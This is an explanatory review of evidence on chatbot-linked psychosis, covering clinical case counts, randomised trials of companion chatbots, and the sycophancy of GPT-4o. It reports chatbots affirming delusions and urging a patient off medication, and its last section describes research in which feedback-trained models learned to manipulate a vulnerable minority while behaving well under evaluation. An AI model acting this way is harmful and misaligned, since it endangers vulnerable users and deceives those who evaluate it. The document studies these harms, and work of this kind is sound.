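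The finding that drew most attention is that 17 of the 28 (61%) were in their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be particularly vulnerable to chatbots early in a psychotic illness. That inference depends on the share of all Vanderbilt's patients with psychosis who were in a first episode, which the study does not give. If the share was 60%, first-episode patients had about the same risk as the others, but if it was 20%, they had about six times the risk. Psychotic illnesses often last for decades, so first episodes are normally a minority and the inference is probably right. Part of the apparent difference in risk may still arise because clinicians tend to take a fuller history from new patients than from those they have treated for years.

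Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 interactions after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for its sycophancy. That period covers 57% of the study, so 16 cases would be expected if they were spread evenly over time. The surplus is consistent with GPT-4o causing harm, but chatbot use was also growing quickly, and news coverage was giving clinicians a reason to ask about it. Clinicians named ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and for the last eight months of the study, ChatGPT's main model was GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o.

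### Catalyst, amplifier, co-author, object

Bergson and colleagues also sorted the 28 cases by the role the chatbot had played. They used a typology from *The Lancet Digital Health* by the computer scientist Matthew Flathers, the patient adviser Spencer Roux and the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous, who specialises in psychosis. Torous explained its four roles in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026).

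| Role | What the chatbot does | Torous's example | Vanderbilt cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalyst | Triggers psychosis in someone who had none before | A person who was unlikely to fall ill does so after starting to use a chatbot | 3 |
| Amplifier | Worsens symptoms that already exist | A patient is managing an illness well until a romance with a chatbot keeps them up all night | 18 |
| Co-author | Builds up a harmful story with the user and encourages risky action | A British teenager broke into Windsor Castle in 2021 intending to kill the Queen | 0 |
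| Object | Becomes what the delusion is about | A person developing schizophrenia believes that the chatbot has supernatural powers | 6 |

One case fitted none of the roles.

The distinction matters because the roles differ in what would have happened without the chatbot. A catalyst case would not have occurred, and an amplifier case would have been milder. In Torous's example of the object role, the person would probably have developed schizophrenia anyway. Torous thinks catalyst cases are very rare. After reading about AI psychosis in the news, he expected a wave of patients in his clinic, but it never came. His experience can be consistent with that of the Vanderbilt clinicians, because 28 patients in 40 months is about one every six weeks for an entire medical center, and a single psychiatrist could easily see none.

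The count of three catalyst cases depends heavily on how "catalyst" is defined. Torous defines a catalyst case as one in a person with no history of psychotic illness, and an amplifier case as one in a person with a documented history of psychosis or delusions. Bergson and colleagues counted a case as a catalyst only if the person had previously been healthy, and as an amplifier if the person already had symptoms. Since 17 patients were in a first episode and only ten cases fell outside the amplifier group, at least seven of the amplifier cases must have been first episodes. Those seven could not be amplifier cases under Torous's definition. If the chatbot had set off the psychosis in all of them, the number of catalyst cases would rise from three to ten.

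Ms. A, the patient in San Francisco, falls between the two definitions because she had never been psychotic before but had not been healthy either. Pierre and colleagues thought she had either a brief psychotic disorder or mania fuelled by sleeplessness. Jutla blamed the way companies design and sell chatbots, but said in Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that the chatbot was unlikely to be the sole cause.

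Pierre and colleagues suspect that many people whom the media described as healthy had risk factors that only a careful history would reveal. The possible factors they list include a family history of psychosis, recent stress, poor sleep, cannabis, caffeine, belief in the paranormal and a willingness to suspend disbelief. Nearly everyone would have at least one of these, so having one cannot explain why only a few people fall ill or help identify whom to protect.

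A Danish man in his twenties is a better candidate for a true catalyst case. His psychiatrists reported in 2026 that he had no personal or family history of mental illness and did not take drugs. While writing his master's thesis, he gave ChatGPT about 200 pages of his diary and asked for a psychological assessment, and he felt that it knew him. Over the following weeks he came to believe that he belonged to a secret resistance movement and could protect Europe from American tariffs by predicting the stock market. ChatGPT encouraged him throughout. Unlike Ms. A, he generally slept around eight hours a night, according to his smartwatch, but he was under strain from his thesis, an injury and serious illness in his family. He is convinced that this would never have happened without ChatGPT. His psychiatrists agree, though they acknowledge that they cannot know what would have happened otherwise.

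### Does 0.013% match OpenAI's 0.07%?

Bergson and colleagues write that their prevalence figure of 0.013% "converges with" OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. OpenAI's figure is more than five times as large, and the two would not support each other even if they were equal.

The Vanderbilt figure includes everyone whose notes described the problem at any point in 176 weeks. If each of the 28 patients was ill for four weeks, fewer than one was ill in an average week. That is about 0.0003% of all the patients, more than 200 times lower than OpenAI's share. The true gap is smaller, because few of the 215,712 patients were in care for the whole period. OpenAI's figure also includes psychosis that has nothing to do with chatbots, whereas the Vanderbilt raters put patients who had only asked for recipes in the neutral group. One would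 also expect a higher rate among people in mental health care than among ChatGPT's users in general. The much lower Vanderbilt rate suggests that clinicians recorded few of the cases, that chatbots had worsened few of the psychoses OpenAI detected, or both.

The denominator is also too broad for the prevalence Bergson and colleagues describe, which is conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis. The 28 had that diagnosis, but the 215,712 are everyone who received mental health care, including people who came for anxiety or insomnia. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder (an invented figure), the share among patients with psychosis would be 0.26%, or 1 in 385.

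### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

Sidse Olsen, Christian Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard had already done a similar search in the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Østergaard had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might fuel delusions in people prone to psychosis. The team searched more than 10.7 million notes on 53,974 patients, from September 2022 to June 2025, for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. They found 181 notes on 126 patients. Two of the researchers separately judged whether chatbot use might have contributed to each patient's symptoms, and discussed the cases they disagreed on.

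They concluded that it had in 38 patients. The largest group was 11 patients with delusions, followed by six with suicidal thoughts or self-harm and five with eating disorders. Smaller numbers had mania, obsessions or other problems. Another 32 patients seemed to have used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company, and 20 had used them for practical tasks. These numbers do not give a ratio of harm to benefit, because psychiatric staff have more reason to record a delusion than a helpful conversation.

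The 38 patients are 0.07% of the 53,974, the same percentage as OpenAI's, but the match is a coincidence because the 38 include people with eating disorders. The 11 patients with delusions, or 0.02%, are the closest equivalent to the Vanderbilt group. Even this comparison is loose, because the Danish count also includes delusions that were merely about a chatbot.

The researchers warned that their counts cannot give a rate of harm and do not prove that chatbots caused any. In Aarhus University's *New research*, a statement about the study, Østergaard called the cases the "tip of the iceberg". He also said that part of the increase over time was probably because staff had become more aware of chatbots. His advice addresses both individual vulnerability and population-level risk. He urges people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder to be cautious with chatbots, and he wants governments to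 regulate the companies.

### The stress-vulnerability model

Joseph Zubin and Bonnie Spring proposed the stress-vulnerability model of psychosis in 1977. In this model, each person has some degree of vulnerability, which comes from genes, early development, childhood trauma or habits of thought. Psychosis begins when stress exceeds what the person can adapt to, so a very vulnerable person may fall ill under ordinary strain and a robust one only under extreme strain, if ever. Later versions add that stress builds up and can lower the amount a person can tolerate.

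Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or “AI Psychosis”*, treat the chatbot as a new source of stress in this model. It is available all night, so people lose sleep using it. It can replace friends who would have contradicted them, and its agreement may strengthen beliefs that a therapist would test. They present this as a hypothesis and suggest testing it by measuring hours of use, especially at night, and checking whether the same amount of use does more harm to people with known vulnerabilities. Clinicians already reason this way about individual patients. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports that clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause.

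Invented numbers show what the model implies. Suppose that people become psychotic when their vulnerability and stress add up to more than 100, and that ordinary life gives everyone 25 points of stress. Anyone whose vulnerability is above 75 will fall ill with or without a chatbot. If heavy chatbot use adds 6 points of stress, people between 69 and 75 will fall ill too. If a better-designed chatbot adds only 2, the additional illness is limited to people between 73 and 75. Everyone harmed is more vulnerable than average, as the individual-vulnerability account holds, but the number harmed depends on how much stress the product adds, as the population-level account holds.

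Some evidence suggests that products differ in this way. In *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional users from features of 40 real case reports and had a language model play them in conversations with six chatbots. Each user appeared in two versions, one with a delusion and one who was only distressed. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 affirmed the delusion to some degree in fewer than 5% of their replies. Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model from Meta, did so in 41%, and three smaller open models did so in 53 to 61%. Because every chatbot was tested with the same characters, differences in the users' vulnerability cannot explain the gap. Like other simulations, though, this one does not show the effect on real people.

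The relevant vulnerability may also be very common. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, point out that people with a psychotic illness tend to jump to conclusions and to see intentions where there are none. They suggest that the weaknesses in previously healthy people may be closer to ordinary confirmation bias or openness to social influence. If they are right, catalyst cases could occur among almost any group of users, although they would still be rare.

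### Vulnerable, but not known to be

First-episode patients partly support the vulnerability account, because many of them were probably becoming ill before the chatbot had any effect. Diel and colleagues note that people in the early stages of a first episode often turn to search engines with questions about their strange perceptions, and they can now ask a chatbot instead. Heavy use may therefore be an early symptom. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it just as plausible that an existing vulnerability leads to intensive use, which then makes the condition worse. Psychosis also tends to begin in the late teens and twenties, when many people use chatbots anyway.

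The same patients are a serious problem for the high-risk strategy. A company that protected only users with a known psychotic illness would have missed 17 of the 28 Vanderbilt patients. It could also protect users who have taken psychiatric medication, since 25 of the 28 had a history of it, including at least 14 of the 17 first-episode patients. However, the records may count drugs that doctors started during the episode itself. Many people have also taken such drugs, and even among Vanderbilt's mental health patients only 1 in 7,700 had a recorded case.

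Better prediction tools exist, but they start from people who are already in contact with psychiatry. *AI could speed up psychosis assessment process, says study* (Bowthorpe, 2026) reports that some language models could identify people at risk with about 80% accuracy from transcripts of psychiatric interviews. *AI predicts mental illness trajectory* (epocrates, 2025) describes a program that another team trained on the records of 24,449 patients in the same Danish service to predict schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A chatbot company doesn't have these interviews or records, but it does have the user's conversations. At least seven of the first-episode patients at Vanderbilt already had symptoms that the chatbot could amplify, and in principle some of those symptoms could have been visible in what they typed.

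### Cases that never enter the records

A search like these can find a case only if the patient reaches the service, somebody mentions the chatbot, and a clinician records it in words the search covers. The Danish man with the stock market delusion mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the emergency department, but the staff did not pursue it. Its part in his illness became known about six months after his discharge, when he read a newspaper article about similar cases and contacted the journalist. *The Parallel Consultation* points out that other patients admit to using a chatbot but withhold what they told it.

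A clinician can also see a chatbot's effect on a patient without knowing that the chatbot caused it. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) summarises the case of a 19-year-old in a first psychotic episode who spent hours each day with a chatbot he called Noah. It told him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to stop taking his antipsychotic. His illness appeared resistant to treatment, and he improved after his doctors switched him to a long-acting injection and helped him reconnect with other people. If they had not learned about the chatbot, they would have recorded that the drug did not work.

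Surveys of the general public and of chatbot users suggest that roughly 25 to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, according to *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*. The Danish notes mentioned chatbots for only 126 of 53,974 patients, or 0.23%. If just a tenth of all these patients had used one, the notes would have mentioned about 1 user in 43. But multiplying the 38 harmed patients by 43 would be wrong, because staff are more likely to record harmful use than harmless use.

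Hospital records omit people who never seek care. People with delusions often do not believe they are ill, and may recover at home, lose a job or a marriage, or die without seeing a psychiatrist. The 16 people in Alexander's survey who had odd new beliefs but no clear psychosis would seldom appear in these records either.

Records can also overstate the chatbot's role. A note that a chatbot made someone worse is a clinician's opinion, sometimes based on what a worried family has said, and the family may have read about AI psychosis in the news. Bergson and colleagues therefore want studies that follow patients over time and include their chat logs. The San Francisco psychiatrists who treated Ms. A also hope to learn from chat logs, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

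Researchers could avoid judging which cases chatbots caused by counting all first episodes of psychosis and watching for a rise. This would detect only a large effect. At the usual rate of about 25 per 100,000 people a year, the Central Denmark Region would have some 350 new cases annually. If chatbots raised that by a tenth, there would be 35 more, and chance alone can move the yearly count by that much. Torous expected a wave of cases and did not see one, which is good evidence that chatbots have not doubled the rate of psychosis but little evidence against an increase of a tenth. Among 800 million users, that increase would mean 20,000 additional first episodes a year.

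## Randomised trials of companion-like chatbots

Randomised trials can show how groups of people would have fared without a chatbot, or with a different one, which hospital records cannot. Researchers assign the versions at random, so the groups start out much alike in loneliness, illness and everything else, and any later difference between them comes from either the chatbot or luck. Such trials have now measured attachment, loneliness and mood, but none was nearly large enough to measure psychosis or suicide.

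### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

The largest trials come from the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 3,534 UK adults to talk to Llama-3.1-70B, one of Meta's open models. They varied how strongly the model sought a relationship with its user through behaviours such as joking, claiming to have feelings, disclosing things about itself and showing an interest in the person's life.

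They controlled this with a "steering vector". A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers. The researchers used thousands of pairs of warm and cold replies to learn another list, v, that makes the replies warmer when added to the model's own numbers, h, at one stage of the computation. The model then continues from h + λv, where λ is the dose. The trials used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. Users can often override a written instruction to be warm or cold through conversation, but they could not easily override the vector. Raising λ also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, so people with the warmer versions probably got more agreement as well as more warmth.

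In the four-week arm, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers randomly assigned each person's dose, whether they discussed their emotional lives or British policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In the single-exposure arm, 1,506 other people had one session and answered questions again a month later. The researchers did not randomise people between the two arms, so only comparisons within an arm are experimental.

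Every Friday, participants in the four-week arm rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. This "separation distress" was 6.04 points higher with the warm models (λ above zero) than with the cold ones (λ below zero). Participants with warm models also felt about 10 points better understood and were nearly 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. A single session had no detectable effect on that interest a month later. Participants rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth.

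Attachment peaked at the moderate dose of 0.5, and the full dose seems to have put people off. Kirk and colleagues also had another language model rate the warmth of 100 models released from 2023 to 2025, and the median 2025 model scored about 0.28 on their scale. If that estimate is right, companies could still make users more attached by making their products somewhat warmer.

None of this had a discernible effect on psychosocial health, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social ties. The difference between warm and cold models was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). The topic made a small difference, as people who discussed their emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who debated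 policy. Compared with the single-exposure group, those who debated policy had improved and those who discussed their emotions had stayed about the same, which suggests that the latter missed out on a benefit rather than being harmed.

The 6-point difference is good evidence for one part of the population-level account, because participants were randomly assigned to different designs of the product. But the outcome was sadness at the end of a week's conversations, which is not an illness.

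Kirk and colleagues also looked for signs of dependency in individuals. They classed 23% of participants as wanting the model more while liking it less, because their separation distress rose over the month as their enjoyment fell. For every 23 people given a warm model instead of a cold one, one additional person fell into this class. When warm models and emotional topics were compared with cold models and policy topics, there was one additional person for every 11. These figures are less alarming than they sound, because the classification depends on the direction of each trend and not its size. Somebody whose sadness rose by two points while their enjoyment fell slightly would count. Separation distress also rose on average in every condition, mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose the model.

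### Heavy use was not randomised

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They found no significant effect of any of these conditions on loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use.

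The trial is better known for a correlation, reported by 404 Media among others, between higher daily use and more loneliness and dependence. Participants chose how much to use ChatGPT beyond the minimum, and those who used it more had worse outcomes in every condition. People who trusted the chatbot more or found it more socially attractive were also more dependent on it, and the first version of the paper linked a stronger tendency to become attached to others with greater loneliness. All these links could arise because lonely people seek out a chatbot, as the vulnerability account would suggest, or because long hours with one make people lonely. The trial cannot show which explanation is right. It also cannot compare using ChatGPT with not using it, because everyone in it used ChatGPT.

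In a trial reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked the websites in their browsers. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also met more people in person. The difference was still there two weeks after the restriction ended. Mood and general well-being did not change detectably. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for work, so the effect on loneliness probably had little to do with AI companionship. Some said they had started asking friends and colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked a chatbot.

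The effect of stopping was unrelated to how long people said they used AI each day, whereas the heaviest users should have gained most if hours of use caused the loneliness. The effect was larger for people who had held their accounts longer, perhaps because AI had become a bigger part of their routines, though early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The trial has some weaknesses. By the final survey, 26% of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. Everyone knew which group they were in. Participants had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably kept out the people most attached to it.

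Longer observational studies have not settled whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults for a year. Increased social use of chatbots predicted greater loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure, feeling less connected to other people predicted later increases in chatbot use.

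The effect of a chatbot also depends on what people would otherwise be doing. beSpacific's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* gives the abstract of a trial in which 296 first-term students spent two weeks talking to a chatbot, texting a stranger or keeping a short journal. Texting a stranger was better for loneliness than talking to the chatbot. Purpose-built software may do better than a general companion. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), loneliness fell faster among students given a well-being app called Flourish than among those not given it.

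### Thirty-one vulnerable people and a word game

Only one of these trials directly tested whether vulnerable people react differently to a companion chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, an AI companion, or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. Replika users reported a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end. Four weeks later, 22% of those who replied had kept using Replika for at least a while, compared with 62% for the word games.

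To test whether vulnerability mattered, the researchers used a clustering algorithm to divide the 78 Replika users into a vulnerable group of 31 and a less vulnerable group of 47, based on their mental health conditions, loneliness, social health, self-esteem and neuroticism. The two groups did not differ significantly in how strong they reported the effects on their relationships to be (p = 0.40).

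This result is weak evidence against the vulnerability account. With groups of 31 and 47, a test has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.65 standard deviations or more, which is large for three weeks of short chats. The measure also didn't distinguish harm from benefit, so "very harmful" and "very helpful" got the same score. If Replika had harmed the vulnerable people as much as it helped the others, the two groups would have had the same scores. Participants also judged the effect themselves. Those who saw Replika as more humanlike believed it had helped their relationships more, but did not score detectably better on the social health questionnaire.

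### A small shift in everyone or a large one in a few

An average effect is compatible with very different effects on individuals. Suppose that a fifth of participants are vulnerable and that a warm chatbot raises separation distress by 6 points on average. The vulnerable fifth might account for all, some or none of the difference between that result and zero beyond what everyone else experiences:

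| | Effect on the vulnerable fifth | Effect on everyone else | Average effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reacts alike | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| The vulnerable react twice as strongly | 10 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| Only the vulnerable react | 30 | 0 | 6 | 30 |

An interaction test distinguishes these possibilities. Researchers estimate the effect of the chatbot separately in each group and then test whether the two effects differ. In a regression this is the coefficient b₃ in

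outcome = b₀ + b₁ × chatbot + b₂ × vulnerable + b₃ × chatbot × vulnerable,

where "chatbot" and "vulnerable" are each 1 or 0. The coefficient b₂ only measures how vulnerable people differ from others without the chatbot. Finding that lonely people were sadder at the end of a trial is therefore not an interaction, because they may have been just as much sadder at the start.

In their main results, Kirk and colleagues do not report whether the effects differed by earlier loneliness or mental health. They adjust for people's health at the start, which makes the estimate of the average effect more precise but does not show whether the effect varied between people. The interval for the average effect on emotional health extends to a loss of 0.05 standard deviations. That would be trivial if everyone lost the same amount, but a loss of half a standard deviation in one person in ten, with no effect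 on the rest, would give the same average. The researchers have published their data, and the trial is probably large enough to test for such differences. If a fifth of participants were vulnerable, the margin of error on the difference in effect between them and everyone else would be about 2.5 times that on the average effect, or roughly 0.13 standard deviations.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes, regardless of their answer. Among the 944 people in the analysis, only those who had wanted the AI rated it well above a human listener for empathy and enjoyment, so the AI's average advantage on those ratings came from that group.

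The effect on later preferences was different because it was about equally large whichever partner people had wanted at first. Afterwards, 70.1% of the people who had talked to the AI chose an AI for the next such conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. Shi and colleagues also returned to the 981 people in the MIT and OpenAI trial and found that a month of daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations turned personal. Wanting to talk to an AI is not a disorder, so neither result concerns vulnerability to illness. However, they show that one product can have a concentrated effect on one outcome and a widespread effect on another.

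Interaction tests are easy to misuse because there are so many traits to try. In *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a single session with a chatbot designed to reduce distress, none of the six traits named in advance, including attachment anxiety, significantly changed the effect. The researchers then found larger effects among men (p = 0.003) and younger people (p = 0.044). The age result is about what would be expected by chance after several tests, and the stronger result for men still needs another trial.

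A test also works only if researchers have measured the right trait. If the warm chatbot raised scores by 60 points in one person in ten and had no effect on the rest, the average effect would be 6 points. But if the questionnaires didn't identify the people who reacted, every statistical interaction between a measured trait and the chatbot would be near zero. Scores would still be more spread out in the group with the warm chatbot. If the standard deviation were 30 points in the comparison group, it would be about 35 in the warm chatbot group, provided the strong reactors were otherwise typical and the scale had room for their scores. Comparing the spread would therefore be a useful check for a hidden minority, though it could easily miss a very small one.

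### What no cases among 2,028 people would mean

Psychosis and suicidal crises are too rare for trials of this size to detect reliably. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button to report harm, but people pressed it only for technical problems. The questionnaires did not ask about psychosis or suicidal thoughts. Even if the researchers had checked and found no cases in the four-week arm, that would not have ruled out a rare risk.

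If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate reasonably compatible with a count of zero, which is about 3/n. For 2,028 people, that rate is about 0.15%, which would be 1.2 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025.

| If there were no cases among | People | Highest compatible rate | Equivalent among 800 million |
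|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the four-week arm | 2,028 | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Those who completed it | 1,820 | 0.16% | 1.3 million |
| Those given a warm model | about 800 | 0.37% | 3 million |
| Replika users in the word-game trial | 78 | 3.8% | 30 million |

These figures are upper limits, not estimates. The 0.15% matches the share of users who OpenAI says show signs of suicidal planning each week, but only by coincidence. The second row matters because someone who became seriously ill might well have dropped out, and the third because the warm models are the ones suspected of causing harm.

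A four-week trial of 2,028 people could miss even a large increase in psychosis. At the usual rate of about 25 first episodes per 100,000 people a year, the expected number of cases in such a trial is 0.04. If the chatbot multiplied that rate by ten, about two trials in three would still have no cases. A trial with a good chance of detecting a doubling would need about 94,000 people in each of two groups for a year, and detecting a 10% increase would take about 6.6 million in each. Only a chatbot company has that many users, and it would still need a way to find out who had become ill.

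### Small doses and missing users

The trials therefore support the population-level account for attachment and for preferences about whom to talk to, since researchers changed both in broad samples by changing the chatbot or assigning people to use one. The Oxford trial found no average harm to health, as the vulnerability account would predict if most users are fine. But a population-level harm could be too small on average for a trial of this size to detect, and nobody has yet shown that vulnerable people react more strongly.

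Both accounts also involve much heavier use than the trials did. At five to ten minutes a session, participants in the four-week arm spent about two to three and a half hours in total with the model. The minimum total was just over two hours in the MIT and OpenAI trial and three and a half in the Replika trial. Some teenagers talk to ChatGPT for more than three hours without a break, and Ms. A fell ill after a night of talking to it. A harm that begins only after long or sleepless sessions would not have appeared in any of these trials, and it would be unethical to assign people to such sessions.

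Heavy users of companion chatbots are difficult to study in other ways too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and tried to survey them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers adjusted statistically for the 743 who didn't answer, but that group would have included anyone who had become seriously ill or died.

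## GPT-4o and training on user approval

In April 2025 an OpenAI update unintentionally made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, so flattering and agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days. The change was similar to the one the Oxford researchers made when they gave about 800 volunteers a warmer chatbot, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI then explained in unusual detail how its training had gone wrong.

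### The April 2025 update

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained at once about unearned praise. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

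OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* first attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a second, more specific explanation, the company said it had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

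*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI ran an A/B test, which gives different versions of a product to different users and compares the results. Users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily. Before the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that HH went too far in prolonging conversations and validating people. OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, and the company released HH based on the A/B results, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

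The version OpenAI restored, known as GG, was also sycophantic. OpenAI had released GG in late March and did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. The training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was new in the April update, so it cannot explain the sycophancy in March, which complicates OpenAI's official explanation.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. A list of cases cannot show how much the sycophantic versions added to the background rate of such crises. OpenAI has no earlier count for comparison because it was not then searching conversations for signs of distress. The dates of the Vanderbilt cases are also inconclusive.

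GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. After protests, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo setting a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Some business and education customers could use it in customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Software developers can use two versions until OpenAI shuts them down on 14 January 2027.

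By January 2026 only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o on a given day, but most users do not pay for ChatGPT and so could not have chosen it. The figure is therefore weaker evidence than it seems against Joseph Pierre's suspicion that the trait that endangers a few users also gives the product its mass appeal. OpenAI also said that feedback from people who liked GPT-4o had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so people may have left the old model partly because the new ones had become more like it.

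### How approval becomes a trait

After a model has learned to predict text and imitate good answers, OpenAI trains it with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. One signal might score accuracy, another safety, and another whether users like the answer.

With only two signals, the total would be

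reward = main signal + w × approval,

where w is the weight that developers give to approval. Suppose that when a user describes a shaky business idea, 65% of users would give a thumbs-up to a flattering answer and 60% to a candid one. Flattery then gains 0.05 in approval. Suppose also that the main signal marks it down by 0.03. If w is 0.5, flattery gains 0.025 and loses 0.03, so training favours candour. If w is 0.7, it gains 0.035 and training favours flattery. A modest change in the weight reverses the outcome, which is consistent with OpenAI's account of several harmless-looking changes adding up to a bad one.

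Because the same trained network answers everyone, a tendency to agree that earns approval on business plans and poems can also appear when a user writes that the neighbours are spying on them. Most users lose little beyond an honest opinion, but a person who is becoming delusional may lose the only correction they would have received at the time.

That injury barely changes the reward. If flattery sent one user in 100,000 into a crisis, and all of those users pressed thumbs-down, average approval would fall by 0.00001, which is 5,000 times smaller than the gain of 0.05. Someone whose delusion the chatbot has just confirmed would more likely press thumbs-up. An A/B test would miss the harm too, because if the excess risk were 1 per 100,000 a year, a week-long test on 100,000 people would produce about 0.02 additional cases.

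Dohnány and colleagues call this kind of problem proxy failure. Developers want answers that serve people well in the long run, but they can only measure something simpler, and a system that maximises that measure drifts from what they wanted. Paid raters can cause the same drift as users, because they also like to hear their beliefs confirmed. That may be why GPT-4o was already flattering people in March. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any training on thumbs-up data risky: "I don't think we understand all the ways it can go wrong."

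### Singling out two users in a hundred

Training on approval can also produce a chatbot that manipulates only some users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on the approval of simulated users, in settings that included therapy-like conversations and requests for advice. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, meaning that they approved of harmful encouragement, the models learned to recognise them from what they wrote and manipulate them, while behaving well with everyone else. One model urged a fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through the week.

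Invented numbers can illustrate the incentive. Suppose a manipulative answer raises approval by 40 percentage points among the 2% of users who are vulnerable and lowers it by 40 points among the rest. Giving that answer to everyone would cut average approval by 38.4 points, so training would discourage it. Giving it only to vulnerable users would raise the average by 0.8 points. A model that can tell the two groups apart therefore gets slightly higher approval by manipulating only the vulnerable, and reinforcement learning is good at finding small advantages like this.

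Such a model would also be hard to detect. If evaluators tested it on 20 randomly chosen users, there would be a 67% chance that none belonged to the vulnerable 2%. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tried adding safety training and having another model filter out bad answers. Both helped in some settings and backfired in others, sometimes by making the manipulation subtler.

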